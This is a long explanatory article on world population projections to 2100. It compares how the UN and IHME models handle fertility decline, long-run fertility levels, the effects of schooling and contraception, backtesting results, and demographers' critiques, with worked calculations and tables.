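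Over a longer period, the method erred in the opposite direction. When Alkema and colleagues fitted it to data up to 1980, fertility in 2005–2010 was below the median projection in 61 per cent of countries. The model projects the average of past experience, and whole groups of countries can depart from that average together, so its projected declines can be too fast in some cases and too slow in others.

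The idea that changes in fertility depend on its current level has held up better. Ciganda and colleagues trained a neural network on the fertility histories of 230 countries and territories, without specifying phases or a decline curve. Its forecasts fifteen years ahead were as accurate as the UN model's. In these forecasts, the current TFR largely determines whether fertility rises or falls, and the recent trend mainly affects the size of the change.

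### How much of the 2100 total depends on Africa

An error in projected African fertility affects the world projection more each decade, as the region's share of births grows. IHME's *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950-2021, with forecasts to 2100* estimates that sub-Saharan Africa had 29 per cent of the world's births in 2021 and forecasts 41 per cent in 2050 and 54 per cent in 2100. *Forecasting Africa's fertility decline by female education groups* (Adhikari et al., 2024) calls the speed of Africa's fertility decline a key determinant of future world population growth.

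A rough calculation shows the effect of a stall in fertility decline. In the first case, the region's TFR starts at 4.3, about its present level, and falls by 0.05 a year until it reaches 2.1 in 2068. Births stay at about 45 million a year. In the second case, fertility stalls everywhere in the region for ten years, then falls at the same pace. The table leaves out people born before 2024, whose numbers are the same in both cases.

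| Year of birth | Alive in 2100 without the stall (billions) | Extra births | Extra people in 2100 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2051 | 1.0 | 11% | 0.11 |
| 2052–2079 | 1.2 | 29% | 0.34 |
| 2080–2100 | 0.9 | 29% | 0.27 |
| Total | 3.1 | | 0.72 |

The stall raises the birth rate by an average of 11 per cent up to 2051. Between 2052 and 2079, the birth rate is 16 per cent higher and there are 11 per cent more mothers, so there are 29 per cent more births. After that, the birth rate is the same with or without the stall, but there are still more mothers.

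A ten-year stall across the region would therefore add about 0.7 billion people to the world in 2100, half the gap between the UN's and IHME's totals. If fertility instead fell twice as fast for ten years, the 2100 population would be about 0.5 billion smaller. The 0.7 billion is an extreme case, because nothing on record suggests that the whole region would stall at once. A stall in countries with a third of the region's births would still add more than 0.2 billion.

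## The long-run fertility level

In countries already below replacement, where two-thirds of humanity lives, future population depends more on where fertility settles than on how fast it falls. The UN's model therefore gives every country a long-run fertility level, the value around which its TFR fluctuates once the decline has ended. This assumption affects the world's projected population in 2100 more than any other in the model, but the evidence for it is thin. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) calls future trends in low-fertility countries highly uncertain because there are very few historical examples to base projections on.

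### How the model pulls fertility towards a level

Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, describe the model for phase III. It is a first-order autoregressive process, which means that each value depends on the one immediately before it:

next TFR = μ + ρ × (present TFR − μ) + random term

Here μ is the long-run level, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between the TFR and μ that remains after one step. Raftery and colleagues fixed μ at 2.1 and used the records of 21 countries to estimate ρ at 0.89 per five-year step and the standard deviation of the random term at 0.10.

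If a country has a TFR of 1.2 and a long-run level of 1.62, the average in the UN's 2024 edition, the gap is 0.42. After five years 89 per cent of the gap remains, or 0.37, so without a random term the TFR is 1.25. The TFR reaches 1.41 after 30 years, when half the gap has closed, and 1.55 after 75 years. The UN's projection for Italy is similar, with a TFR of 1.2 in 2024 and 1.4 in 2054.

The same formula pulls fertility down when it is above the long-run level, μ. A country's TFR does not settle at μ, because the formula adds a new random term in every period. With these values, the TFR would eventually spend about two-thirds of the time within 0.2 of μ.

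### From replacement level to 1.62

Early UN projections generally assumed that fertility would settle at about replacement level. By the 2008 edition, the UN had lowered this to 1.85 children per woman. It assumed that fertility above 1.85 would fall to that level and stay there, and that fertility below it would rise by 0.05 children per woman every five years until it reached 1.85.

The 2010 edition, the first with the method of Alkema and colleagues, raised the level again. Raftery and colleagues explain that μ was 2.1 for every country, so that low-fertility countries in Europe slowly climbed back towards replacement. (The UN Population Division gives a different account in its latest methodology report, which dates the end of the 1.85 assumption to after the 2010 edition. Raftery's co-author Patrick Gerland worked at the Division, and their paper sets out the 2010 formula in detail,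 so their version is probably right.)

The demographers Basten, Coleman and Gu objected in 2012 that nothing justified such a recovery in fertility in South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan. The statistical agencies there projected lower fertility than the UN did, and surveys gave no sign that people wanted more children. They argued that the assumption came largely from European experience.

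Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept this criticism, but they changed the model to allow for it. Each country now has its own μ and ρ, drawn from worldwide distributions, much like the parameters of the decline curve. They ran both versions for the 21 countries then in phase III. Projections for the Netherlands and most of the others hardly changed. Only Singapore's projection changed much, with fertility levelling off at 1.5 instead of 2.1. Later UN editions have used the country-specific version.

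The table follows a country with a TFR of 1.2 under each set of rules, without random terms. The last column uses the 2014 value of ρ for simplicity, although the UN now estimates it separately for each country.

| Years from the start | 2008 edition: steps of 0.05 up to 1.85 | 2010 edition: pull towards 2.1 | 2024 edition: pull towards the average level, 1.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
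| 30 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.41 |
| 50 | 1.70 | 1.82 | 1.49 |
| 75 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 1.55 |

### Which countries supply the evidence

In the 2024 edition, the UN Population Division uses data from the 39 countries or areas in phase III to estimate the long-run level. Thirty-one are European, and the others are Australia, Barbados, China, Cuba, Hong Kong, Japan, Macao and the United States. The Division caps the world mean of the country levels at 2.1, though a single country's level can be higher. It sets no explicit lower limit on the levels, apart from the floor of 0.5 on every simulated TFR. With these settings, the projected average TFR across the 39 in 2100 is 1.62, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.33 to 1.85.

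Phase III begins only after two successive rises in fertility, so every country on the list has recovered at least once. A country whose fertility fell and stayed low remains in phase II, however long ago it fell below replacement, and is not used to estimate the level at which fertility settles.

South Korea is the clearest example of a country whose long-run fertility level the model cannot estimate from its own record. *Probabilistic Projection of Subnational Total Fertility Rates* (2017) notes that this is true of all countries that have not reached phase III. Their levels have to come from the worldwide distribution, which is based on countries where fertility has recovered. Once a simulated path for South Korea enters phase III, it typically moves towards a level about twice the country's present TFR of 0.8.

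The bias is smaller than the rule suggests, because a country stays on the list if its fertility falls again. The 39 include China, whose TFR has since dropped to about 1, and Italy and Japan, where it is now 1.2 or less. Their recent declines pull the estimated average down. In 2014 Raftery and colleagues concluded that the data practically ruled out a world mean below 1.6, so the current figure of 1.62 is close to the lowest value they thought possible.

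Short records are another weakness. The 21 countries in the 2014 estimate supplied 54 five-year periods, or about 13 years each, while the estimated ρ implies that the gap between a country's TFR and its long-run level takes 30 years to halve. If a country's TFR rises from 1.3 to 1.4 in ten years, it could be heading for 1.62 and closing 17 per cent of the remaining gap every five years, or heading for 2.1 and closing 6 per cent. Both paths fit the ten years of data equally well, but they are far apart by 2100.

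The UN currently expects small recoveries in fertility. Its fertility report covers 72 countries and areas that were below replacement by 1994. The number with a TFR under 1.4 is projected to fall from 24 in 2024 to 14 in 2054, and none is projected to rise above 1.8. The intervals are wide. For China in 2054, the central value is 1.2 and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.6 to 1.7. Even a small recovery matters for births. The UN projects 6.1 million births in China in 2054, compared with 4.5 million if the TFR stays at its 2024 level.

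### Why fertility might recover

The best argument for recovery is that postponed births hold down the TFR only temporarily. As a rough approximation:

TFR = average number of children over a lifetime × (1 − yearly rise in the average age at birth)

If women have 1.7 children on average and the average age at birth rises by 0.15 years every year, the total fertility rate (TFR) is 1.7 × 0.85, or about 1.45. When the age stops rising, the TFR returns to 1.7, although women have no more children over their lifetimes, on average, than before.

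Much of the rise in European fertility in the 2000s happened this way. Ciganda and colleagues recount that the TFR fell below 1.3 in much of southern, central and eastern Europe in the 1990s, then rose in most of those countries. In 2014, Raftery and colleagues described the recovery as a well-documented trend.

Women also cannot postpone having children indefinitely. In 1994, mothers' average age at birth was below 30 in every country with a long history of low fertility. By 2024, it was above 30 in two-thirds of these countries and above 32 in twelve. The United Nations expects it to exceed 32 in 22 countries by 2054, so the delay may continue to hold down the TFR for some time. The United Nations also notes that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they want, so fertility could rise somewhat if having children becomes easier.

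However, the end of postponement can raise the TFR only as far as the number of children women have over their lifetimes. If that number is falling too, the TFR will recover to a lower level than before postponement began.

### Why it might not

Most of the European rise ended with the financial crisis of 2008. Fertility then fell in Australia and the United States, which had been only slightly below replacement for decades, and in the Nordic countries, which demographers had long cited as examples of good family policy. England and Wales have since reached a record low of 1.41, according to Economics Observatory (2026). In East Asia, IntelliNews' *The baby bust* lists recent TFRs of 0.72 in Taiwan, 0.93 in China and 1.13 in Japan. The United Nations now considers it certain that fertility this low, if it lasts, will mean that women have fewer children over their lifetimes.

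Lifetime figures avoid the distortion from postponement, but researchers can't calculate them until women are past childbearing age. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that where lifetime fertility has fallen low, it has not rebounded. By their count, quoted in the blog post *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), there are 24 countries where some generation of women averaged fewer than 1.9 children, and no later generation in any of them has averaged as many as 2.1.

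Rising childlessness accounts for 37 per cent of the decline in fertility between women born in 1956 and women born in 1976 in the countries with detailed records, and smaller families among mothers account for the rest. *Childless or Child-fewer?* (Geruso and Spears, 2025) reports that in many populations even the women who have children average too few to replace a generation.

Government policy has not changed the long-run fertility level. When Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost unobtainable, its total fertility rate (TFR) rose briefly, but women's lifetime fertility did not change. A jump in the TFR after a new policy may therefore mean only that women had the same number of children earlier.

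This is strong evidence against the long-run level of 2.1 in the 2010 edition. It is weaker evidence against 1.62, since a country could climb from 1.2 to 1.5 and still be far below replacement. The UN itself considers a return to 2.1 within 30 years very unlikely for countries with very low fertility.

Under the more pessimistic low-fertility trap hypothesis, low fertility reinforces itself. Young people who grew up among few children want smaller families, and couples put off having children if they doubt that they can live as well as their parents did. The number of mothers also shrinks, which reduces births but not the TFR. The UN Population Division cites this hypothesis in support of keeping projected fertility low in the near future where it has shown no sign of rising.

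In *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov point to sizeable populations with TFRs of 0.6 to 0.8 where most people consider one child ideal. If such preferences spread, a long-run level of 1.62 would be much too high for those places. But very low fertility is not always permanent. Romania, Germany and Slovenia all had it in 2006, and their fertility rose substantially over the next 15 years.

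### Testing recovery against the record

Ciganda and colleagues provide the most direct test of how the UN model handles recovery. They gathered 55,194 estimates of the TFR between 1950 and 2025. Nearly all came from the UN's collection of census, survey and register figures, not the adjusted series in *World Population Prospects*. They added recent figures from national statistical offices and regional agencies.

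Their neural network takes twelve years of a country's TFR and forecasts the next fifteen. Its inputs don't identify the country or include data on incomes, schooling or policy. They also fitted a much simpler model, a spline regression, which calculates future fertility from the current TFR and the last three yearly changes.

The researchers made forecasts from 1995, 2000 and 2006, each time using only data up to that year. They re-estimated the UN model on the same data and compared all the forecasts with what happened in 144 countries and territories. The typical error was 8.4 per cent for the network, 8.3 per cent for the spline, 9.0 per cent for the UN model and 12.6 per cent for an extension of each country's recent trend. The network's overall advantage over the UN model is only about 0.01 children per woman and may be due to chance.

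The difference is clearer at low fertility. For countries that started below 1.5, the network's percentage error was about a fifth lower than the UN model's. The UN model's forecasts for these countries were too high by 0.08 children per woman on average, and by 0.12 in the last five years. Among countries that started between 1.5 and 2.1, almost 20 per cent of outcomes fell below the UN model's 80 per cent interval, about twice the expected share.

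The researchers then looked for the TFR below which fertility tends to rise over the next fifteen years and above which it tends to fall. This turning point was about 1.5 in the observed data, 1.42 for the network, 1.53 for the spline and 1.66 for the UN model. Between 1.5 and 1.66, the UN model therefore forecast small rises where fertility on average declined. The phase III formula would produce this error if the long-run levels were too high, since it pushes fertility up in any country below its long-run level.

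Most of the recoveries did not last. By 2006, 55 countries and territories had recorded a TFR below 1.5. In 40 of them the rate later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of those 40 have since dropped back below 1.5. More than half of the 55 are now at or below the lowest level they had reached by 2006. Several recoveries peaked in 2015 or 2021, just as the fifteen-year test periods ended, so the test favours models that forecast a rise. In 15 countries and territories, a strong rise made the UN model more accurate than the network, and in 11 of them the rise has since reversed.

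Ciganda and colleagues also made new forecasts from 2023 to 2038 for 130 countries and territories, and compared them with the UN's and IHME's published projections:

| | Average TFR, weighted by 2023 population | Countries below 1.5 | Countries below 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported for 2023 | 1.98 | 44 | 19 |
| UN, 2038 | 1.81 | 42 | 11 |
| Neural network, 2038 | 1.76 | 58 | 12 |
| Spline regression, 2038 | 1.75 | 50 | 10 |
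| IHME, 2038 | 1.66 | 57 | 24 |

In the UN's projection, nine of the 44 countries with fertility now below 1.5 children per woman rise above that level by 2038, while none do in the network's. Of the 43 countries between 1.5 and 2.1, seven drop below 1.5 in the UN's projection and 14 in the network's. Few countries are below 1.3 in either projection, but IHME's has twice as many. IHME's average is lower partly because its 2024 figure is already 0.05 below the UN's.

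The new models have also failed in some cases. In 2006, Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea were the only places with a TFR below 1.2. The network, the spline and the UN model all forecast that fertility would rise there, but it fell in all four. Many people in these places were marrying late or not at all, and few had children outside marriage, unlike in much of Europe. Only two populations had a TFR below 1 before 2006, so the network had almost no examples of fertility that low to learn from.

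The network also forecast too little recovery in Romania, Germany and Slovenia, where the UN model did better, and it forecast declines in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Mongolia, where fertility rose. For countries at or above replacement, its forecasts were on average 0.11 too low, slightly worse than the UN model's 0.09. The researchers think the small recoveries they project for the lowest-fertility countries are more likely to be too high than too low.

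The study is limited as evidence about 2100. It covers 15 years at a time, and fertility in low-fertility countries tends to rise and fall together, so the 144 countries provide fewer than 144 independent tests. The versions of the UN model it tested also could not use data on the falls since 2006, which the 2024 edition takes into account. Still, if the observed pattern repeated every 15 years, fertility would settle at around 1.5 children per woman, which is within the UN's interval but about 0.1 below its average. The reversals since the period studied suggest that even 1.5 may be too high.

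### How a small difference compounds

A difference of 0.1 in the TFR matters because its effect compounds with each generation. With low mortality and no migration, each generation has about TFR ÷ 2.1 times as many births as the one before. At a TFR of 1.6, births fall to about 76 per cent of the original number after one generation, 58 per cent after two and 44 per cent after three.

| TFR | Births after one generation | After two | After three |
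|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 73% | 63% |
| 1.6 | 76% | 58% | 44% |
| 1.4 | 67% | 44% | 30% |

After three generations, or roughly 90 years, a country with a TFR of 1.8 has more than twice as many births as one with 1.4. Published figures can differ a little according to the replacement level they assume. Geruso and Spears calculate that at a TFR of 1.5, the size of a generation falls by 44 per cent over two generations, assuming a replacement level of 2.0. With a replacement level of 2.1, the decline is 49 per cent.

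Changing the long-run fertility level has a large effect on the world total by 2100, but not yet its full effect. The phase III formula moves fertility only gradually towards a new level, and most of sub-Saharan Africa will still be above replacement for decades. A rough calculation therefore changes the long-run level only outside sub-Saharan Africa, from 1.62 to 1.33, the bottom of the UN's interval. With ρ at 0.89, the average TFR outside sub-Saharan Africa is lower by 0.08 between 2024 and 2051, by 0.18 between 2052 and 2079, and by 0.23 after that.

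There are 4 per cent fewer births in the first of these periods, 14 per cent fewer in the second, because there are also fewer mothers, and 26 per cent fewer in the third. In the UN's medium scenario, about 2.3, 2.2 and 1.4 billion of the people alive in 2100 were born outside sub-Saharan Africa in the three periods. The lower fertility level therefore reduces the 2100 population by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 billion, or 0.8 billion in total. The table repeats the calculation for other levels.

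| Long-run level outside sub-Saharan Africa | World population in 2100 (billions) |
|---|---|
| 2.10 (UN 2010 edition) | 11.7 |
| 1.85 (top of the UN's 2024 interval) | 10.9 |
| 1.62 (UN 2024 average) | 10.2 |
| 1.50 (observed turning point) | 9.9 |
| 1.33 (bottom of the UN's 2024 interval) | 9.4 |
| 1.20 | 9.1 |

These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because countries such as India, where fertility is still declining in the model, would begin to move towards the new level later. Even so, raising the long-run level from 1.33 to 1.85 adds 1.5 billion people, slightly more than the gap between the UN's and IHME's totals. An error in the starting estimates that fades by mid-century changes the total by about 0.2 billion, and even an extreme ten-year stall across sub-Saharan Africa adds only 0.7 billion.

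The assumed long-run fertility level affects population projections more with each generation after 2100. Gietel-Basten and colleagues calculated that the world's population would fall to between 2.3 and 2.9 billion by 2200 if fertility converged worldwide to about 1.5 children per woman, and grow to between 33 and 37 billion if it converged to about 2.5.

The UN bases its long-run fertility levels entirely on past fertility rates, so its model cannot explain why fertility recovers in one country and not in another. The Wittgenstein Centre relies on expert panels to set its levels, while IHME derives future fertility from forecasts of schooling, contraception and other drivers.

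## Forecasting fertility from education and contraception

IHME's researchers forecast how long girls will stay in school and how many women will get the contraception they want, then use those forecasts to project births. This lets them calculate how population would change if a government built schools faster, which the UN's curves cannot show. But the projected births then depend on the forecasts of schooling and contraception, and on whether these really determine how many children people have.

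### Counting children by generation

In their 2020 study, Vollset and colleagues modelled completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in the same year have had by age 50, instead of the total fertility rate (TFR). Delays in childbearing affect cohort fertility much less than the TFR. In countries below replacement between 1965 and 2017, the TFR rose in 29 per cent of the yearly observations and cohort fertility in only 14 per cent. A model fitted to the TFR can project a lasting recovery when the rate has risen only because women have stopped postponing births.

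The drawback of using lifetime fertility is that it is known only after women finish having children. In the 2024 version of the forecasts, the youngest women with a complete record were born in 1972, so the fitted link between schooling and family size comes entirely from women who turned 25 in 1997 or earlier.

Population projections need birth rates for calendar years, so IHME converts its forecasts for each generation into yearly rates. It uses a second statistical model to spread each generation's children over the childbearing ages, then adds up the rates at all ages in each year. The TFR for 2050, for example, combines the birth rates of 20-year-olds born in 2030, 30-year-olds born in 2020, 40-year-olds born in 2010 and so on.

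### The 2020 model

In simplified form, the main equation is:

lifetime fertility = constant + b × met need + s(schooling) + residual

Schooling is the average number of years of education, and s is a smooth curve fitted to the data. Among fertile, sexually active women who want to avoid or delay a birth, met need is the percentage who use modern contraception or whose partners do. Vollset and colleagues took both values from the year when a generation is 25, because fertility tracked them best at that age. Together the two accounted for 80.5 per cent of the variation in lifetime fertility across countries and 48 years. Adding the share of people living in cities hardly improved the fit.

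To forecast education and contraception, the researchers extended each country's past rate of change, giving recent years more weight. For example, if average schooling is eight years and has lately grown by 1 per cent a year, the forecast reaches nearly eleven years after three decades.

The residual is the part of a country's fertility that schooling and contraception do not explain. Vollset and colleagues projected it as a random walk, a process whose best forecast is always its latest value. If women in a country now have fewer children than their schooling and contraception would suggest, the central forecast therefore keeps that shortfall until 2100. The residual is measured on the scale ln((x − 1) / (10 − x)), where x is lifetime fertility in children per woman, which keeps forecasts between 1 and 10.

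Two invented countries show the effect of keeping each country's gap in the forecast. In the poor one, the equation predicts 5.5 children per woman from schooling and contraception, but women have 4.2, a gap of −0.59 on the stretched scale. In the rich one, it predicts 1.8 and women have 2.2, a gap of +0.46 on the same scale. If both countries later reach levels of schooling and contraception at which the equation alone gives 1.41, adding the old gaps changes the forecast to 1.23 children per woman for the poor country and 1.63 for the rich one.

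The published forecasts have the same odd pattern. Mozambique's TFR falls from 4.16 in 2017 to 1.26 in 2100, below Japan's 1.32. Ethiopia's falls from 4.79 to 1.33, while France stays at 1.78. The most likely reason is the residual. Vollset and colleagues concede that holding it constant for 80 years or more is a strong assumption. They add that if countries moved towards the average, global fertility and population would probably be lower than they forecast.

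### The totals for 2100

In the reference forecast, the world's TFR falls from 2.37 in 2017 to 1.66 in 2100. Population peaks at 9.73 billion in 2064 and falls to 8.79 billion by 2100, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.83 to 11.8 billion. The UN's 2019 projection for 2100 was 10.88 billion. Vollset and colleagues attribute a third of the difference to a faster fertility decline in sub-Saharan Africa and two-thirds to lower fertility in countries below replacement, especially China and India. The UN has since lowered its projection to 10.19 billion, closing about a third of the gap.

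The researchers also ran the model with other paths for the two drivers. In the slower scenario, every country's schooling and met need for contraception improve at the 15th percentile of the rates that countries achieved between 1990 and 2017. The faster and fastest scenarios use the 85th and 99th percentiles. Another scenario assumes that all countries meet the Sustainable Development Goals of universal secondary schooling and universal access to contraception by 2030.

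| Path of schooling and contraception | Year the world's TFR falls below 2.1 | World population in 2100 (billions) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | not this century | 13.6 | 10.7–17.7 |
| Reference | 2034 | 8.79 | 6.83–11.8 |
| Faster | 2029 | 7.67 | 5.88–10.4 |
| Fastest | 2026 | 6.88 | 5.27–9.51 |
| Goals met in 2030 | 2025 | 6.29 | 4.82–8.73 |

Nearly all of this spread comes from countries where fertility is still high. Nigeria's TFR in 2100 is 3.11 in the slower scenario and 1.57 if the goals are met, while China's stays between 1.41 and 1.47 in every scenario. In the slower scenario no country's TFR rises, but the world's ends the century at 2.59, above its present level, because a growing share of births takes place in high-fertility countries.

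The outer scenarios are thought experiments rather than the ends of a likely range. The slower one assumes that education and access to contraception improve unusually slowly in every country for eight decades, and its population total is above the upper end of the reference forecast's interval. Some national results for the 2030 goals are hard to believe. Somalia's population grows from 17 million in 2017 to 63 million in the reference forecast but shrinks to 7 million if the goals are met, and emigration can explain only part of that. The goals can no longer be met. IHME's 2024 version of the schooling goal requires everyone to have 12 years of education by age 25 from 2030 onwards, and the people who turn 25 that year were already 21 in 2026.

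### What changed in 2024

*Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950-2021, with forecasts to 2100* still focuses on lifetime fertility but changes the model in four ways.

It adds the death rate of children under five and population density in habitable areas as drivers. Both could plausibly affect fertility, since parents who fear losing a child may have more children, and crowding makes housing for a family expensive. Density is an awkward driver, though, because it depends on the population that the fertility forecasts are meant to help predict.

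The forecast used to come from a single equation. It is now the simple average of three equations, which use two, three and four drivers of fertility. Averaging reduces the error from choosing the wrong set of drivers, but it does not help if people stop responding to the drivers as they did before.

The lower limit on lifetime fertility is now 0.7 children instead of 1.

The most important change is that the residual now follows a first-order autoregressive process, like the one in the UN's phase III, so a country's unexplained surplus or shortfall fades over time. If half of each gap had faded in the two invented countries, they would end at 1.31 and 1.51 children instead of 1.23 and 1.63.

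The global TFR in the new reference forecast is 1.83 in 2050 and 1.59 in 2100, with a 95 per cent interval for 2100 from 1.25 to 1.96. Annual births fall from 129 million in 2021 to 112 million in 2050 and 72 million in 2100. The number of countries and territories with a TFR above 2.1 falls from 94 in 2021 to 49 in 2050 and six in 2100.

The 2024 study also has a scenario for policies that support parents, such as childcare subsidies and longer parental leave. It assumes that every country introduces them once its TFR drops below 1.75, and that they raise the TFR by 0.2 within five years, an increase that lasts for the rest of the century. Combining these policies with the schooling and contraception goals gives a global TFR of 1.62 in 2100, slightly above the reference forecast, because the gain in low-fertility countries outweighs the faster decline elsewhere.

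IHME assumed the gain of 0.2, basing it partly on past rises in the TFR that coincided with such policies. But the TFR can rise when only the timing of births has changed, which is why IHME models lifetime fertility instead. Vollset and colleagues had themselves noted in 2020 that Sweden's TFR rose from 1.5 in the late 1990s to 1.9, while lifetime fertility there changed much less.

To test the new model, the researchers left out the data for 2007 to 2021, forecast those years and compared the errors with those of a baseline that kept birth rates at their 2007 level. The model had smaller errors in every age group, but fertility fell in much of the world over those years, so almost any model with a built-in decline would have beaten this baseline.

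### Do schooling and contraception cause the decline?

There are good reasons to think that education and contraception lower fertility. A woman with more schooling can earn more, so she gives up more income when she takes time to raise children. Where children are expected to attend school, they cost their parents more and earn less. Contraception lets couples who want a small family have one.

The strong correlation in IHME's data is much weaker evidence of causation than it looks. In most countries, schooling and contraceptive use rose as fertility fell, but incomes, city populations and children's chances of survival also rose, and any of these three could explain part of the decline. Causation can also run the other way, because many girls leave school when they become pregnant.

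Daphne Liu tried to separate these influences in her dissertation, *Statistical Methods for the Analysis and Prediction of Hierarchical Time Series Data* (2023). She asked whether fertility falls faster than the UN's decline curve predicts when schooling or contraceptive use rises quickly. The curve already reflects the usual course of decline, so a general trend towards smaller families should not count as an effect of schooling.

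Before this adjustment, an extra rise of ten percentage points over five years in the share of women with at least lower secondary education was associated with an additional fall of about 0.19 in the TFR. The same rise in modern contraceptive use was associated with an additional fall of 0.39. After the adjustment, both effects were smaller but still clear. The apparent effects of child mortality and urbanization disappeared, which is a reason to doubt how much child mortality adds to IHME's 2024 model in high-fertility countries.

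Liu also found that the effects were weaker in sub-Saharan Africa, which accounts for most of the remaining decline in fertility. In the version without the UN's curve, the effect of contraception there was more than a third smaller. Lower school quality and a preference for larger families may explain this. Her method reduces the risk of confounding but cannot remove it. A government that takes development seriously may build schools and clinics and also change people's ideas about family size, and her estimates would attribute the whole effect to the schools and clinics.

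In *The Global Burden of Disease fertility forecasts*, Alkema (2020), who helped to develop the UN's model, concluded that IHME's equation, which uses met need to forecast fertility, is not a causal model and may overestimate the fall in fertility where few women use modern contraception.

For example, in one country 30 of every 100 women might want to avoid pregnancy and 15 of them use modern contraception, while in another 80 want to avoid it and 40 use contraception. Met need is 50 per cent in both. If it rises to 100 per cent, use rises by 15 women in every 100 in the first country and by 40 in the second, yet the improvement entered in the equation is the same for both. The schooling term may capture some of the difference in what women want, but probably not all. Liu's results support the objection, since the effect she found came mainly from higher contraceptive use and not from a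 reduction in unmet need.

A model driven by schooling also cannot easily explain why fertility is now falling fastest among women with little schooling. Schooling and contraception very probably speed up the decline from high fertility, but by less than the raw correlation implies.

### Schooling and contraception in the UN model

Liu and Raftery (2024), in *Bayesian projections of total fertility rate*, turned this result into a forecast. (This is Daphne Liu, not the Liu who worked with Raftery on estimates of past fertility.) They added three terms to the UN's equation for phase II:

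next TFR = present TFR − expected fall − effect of extra schooling, contraception and income growth + random term

"Extra" means beyond what would happen without a new policy. If schooling rises at the usual pace, the schooling term is close to zero and the projection nearly matches the UN's. The result is a conditional forecast, a probability distribution that holds only if a stated assumption is true. Here the assumption is that countries meet certain goals.

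The estimates of the effects use 1,007 five-year observations from 114 countries, all from periods when fertility was declining from a high level and the TFR was above 2.5. The effects can differ between sub-Saharan Africa and the rest of the world. The projections apply them only to 83 countries where the TFR was still at least 2.1, because schooling may matter less once fertility is low.

Liu's dissertation gives these median results for sub-Saharan Africa. Its schooling goal is lower secondary education for all, which is less demanding than IHME's.

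| Assumption | TFR, 2030–2035 | TFR, 2095–2100 | Population in 2100 (billions) | Reduction (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 3.83 | 2.14 | 3.97 | |
| Schooling goal only, 2030 | 3.55 | 2.20 | 3.72 | 251 |
| Both goals, 2040; contraception meets 75% of demand | 3.46 | 2.15 | 3.49 | 474 |
| Both goals, 2030; contraception meets 75% of demand | 3.38 | 2.17 | 3.48 | 491 |
| Both goals, 2030; contraception meets all demand | 3.27 | 2.16 | 3.39 | 575 |

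Meeting both goals would reduce the region's population in 2100 by about half a billion people, or 12 to 14 per cent. Meeting them ten years late would make that reduction only 17 million smaller. The effect is small compared with the general uncertainty about fertility. With no new policy, the 95 per cent interval for the region's population in 2100 runs from 3.14 to 5.07 billion.

The effects are far larger in IHME's model. For Nigeria, the two models give similar central figures for 2100, 757 million people in Liu's and 791 million in IHME's. Meeting the goals reduces Liu's figure by at most 68 million (9 per cent) and IHME's by 382 million (48 per cent).

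IHME's more ambitious schooling goal explains some of this, but the main reason is how the models use the data. In IHME's equation, the number of children women have depends on the level of schooling and met need for contraception. If a country gives all its young women a secondary education and contraception by 2030, the equation predicts that its families will soon be nearly as small as those in countries that took generations to reach those levels. In Liu and Raftery's model, rapid improvement only speeds up the country's fertility decline, by an amount estimated from changes within countries.

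Liu and Raftery's figure is probably closer to the truth, because the IHME scenario uses differences between countries to predict the effect of sudden changes within one. But it may be somewhat too low. Past improvements in schooling were mostly gradual, so they are weak evidence of what a sudden leap would do. The UN's phase III model also pulls every scenario towards the same long-run level, so by construction the policies cannot lower fertility permanently, and the TFRs in the table are almost equal by 2100.

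### When the drivers reach their ceiling

Met need for contraception cannot exceed 100 per cent, and IHME's measure of schooling stops at 18 years, so as a country approaches these limits, the two drivers can change its forecast fertility less and less. Vollset and colleagues calculated that fertility settles at 1.41 children per woman (interval 1.35 to 1.47) when women have 16 years of education and 95 per cent have access to contraception.

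This figure plays the same role in IHME's model as the long-run level does in the UN's, and it matters just as much. Vollset and colleagues estimate that a difference of 0.1 in the fertility of populations below replacement changes the world total in 2100 by 528 million people. The UN's long-run level at the time was about 1.75, so the gap between the two assumptions changes the 2100 total by about 1.8 billion people.

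The evidence for 1.41 is thin. Hardly any country can have averaged 16 years of schooling among women who had turned 50 by 2017, so the figure probably depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the data. The curve is a natural cubic spline, which continues in a straight line past its last point. The data don't show whether family size keeps falling along that line, levels off or turns upwards.

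Schooling also explains little of the difference in fertility between countries where it is already widespread. IHME's 2020 forecasts of the TFR in 2100 are 2.36 for Israel, 1.78 for France, 1.27 for Singapore and 1.24 for South Korea. Young women in all four countries are well educated, so most of these differences must come from the unexplained residual, which the model carries forward. For low-fertility countries, IHME's method is therefore much closer to the UN's than it first appears. Both extrapolate from past fertility, and education and contraception contribute little to the forecasts.

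Vollset and colleagues had a better argument for a low level, one that did not depend on schooling. They refitted the UN's phase III model to every country with below-replacement fertility, including countries such as Thailand, Greece and South Korea where fertility had not recovered. This lowered the average long-run level from about 1.75 to 1.48.

### The demographers' critique and IHME's reply

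Demographers objected to the 2020 study almost immediately. Gietel-Basten and Sobotka published a critique that year and followed it with *Trends in population health and demography* (2021), a letter to *The Lancet*. Ciganda and colleagues summarize their objections as the uncertain future of the drivers, the quality of the starting data and the treatment of countries that have completed the fertility decline.

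Others objected to how the results were publicized. The Conversation's *Is global fertility really plummeting?*, by signatories of a planned letter to *The Lancet*, criticized the media's "doomsday scenario" and warned that alarm about falling births could encourage governments to restrict reproductive rights. Vollset and colleagues had given the same warning in their paper, so this criticism applies more to the headlines than to the study. In 2024 a demographer wrote for Science Media Centre Spain that the earlier study had been criticized for "methodological inconsistencies" and said its main authors were not fertility experts.

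Vollset, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in the same issue of *The Lancet*, under the same title, that their data and models were transparent and peer-reviewed and followed international guidelines for reporting health estimates. They responded to the criticism that their mortality forecasts were too pessimistic by arguing that mortality has almost no effect on population size and that, given the spread of obesity, the forecasts might even have been too optimistic.

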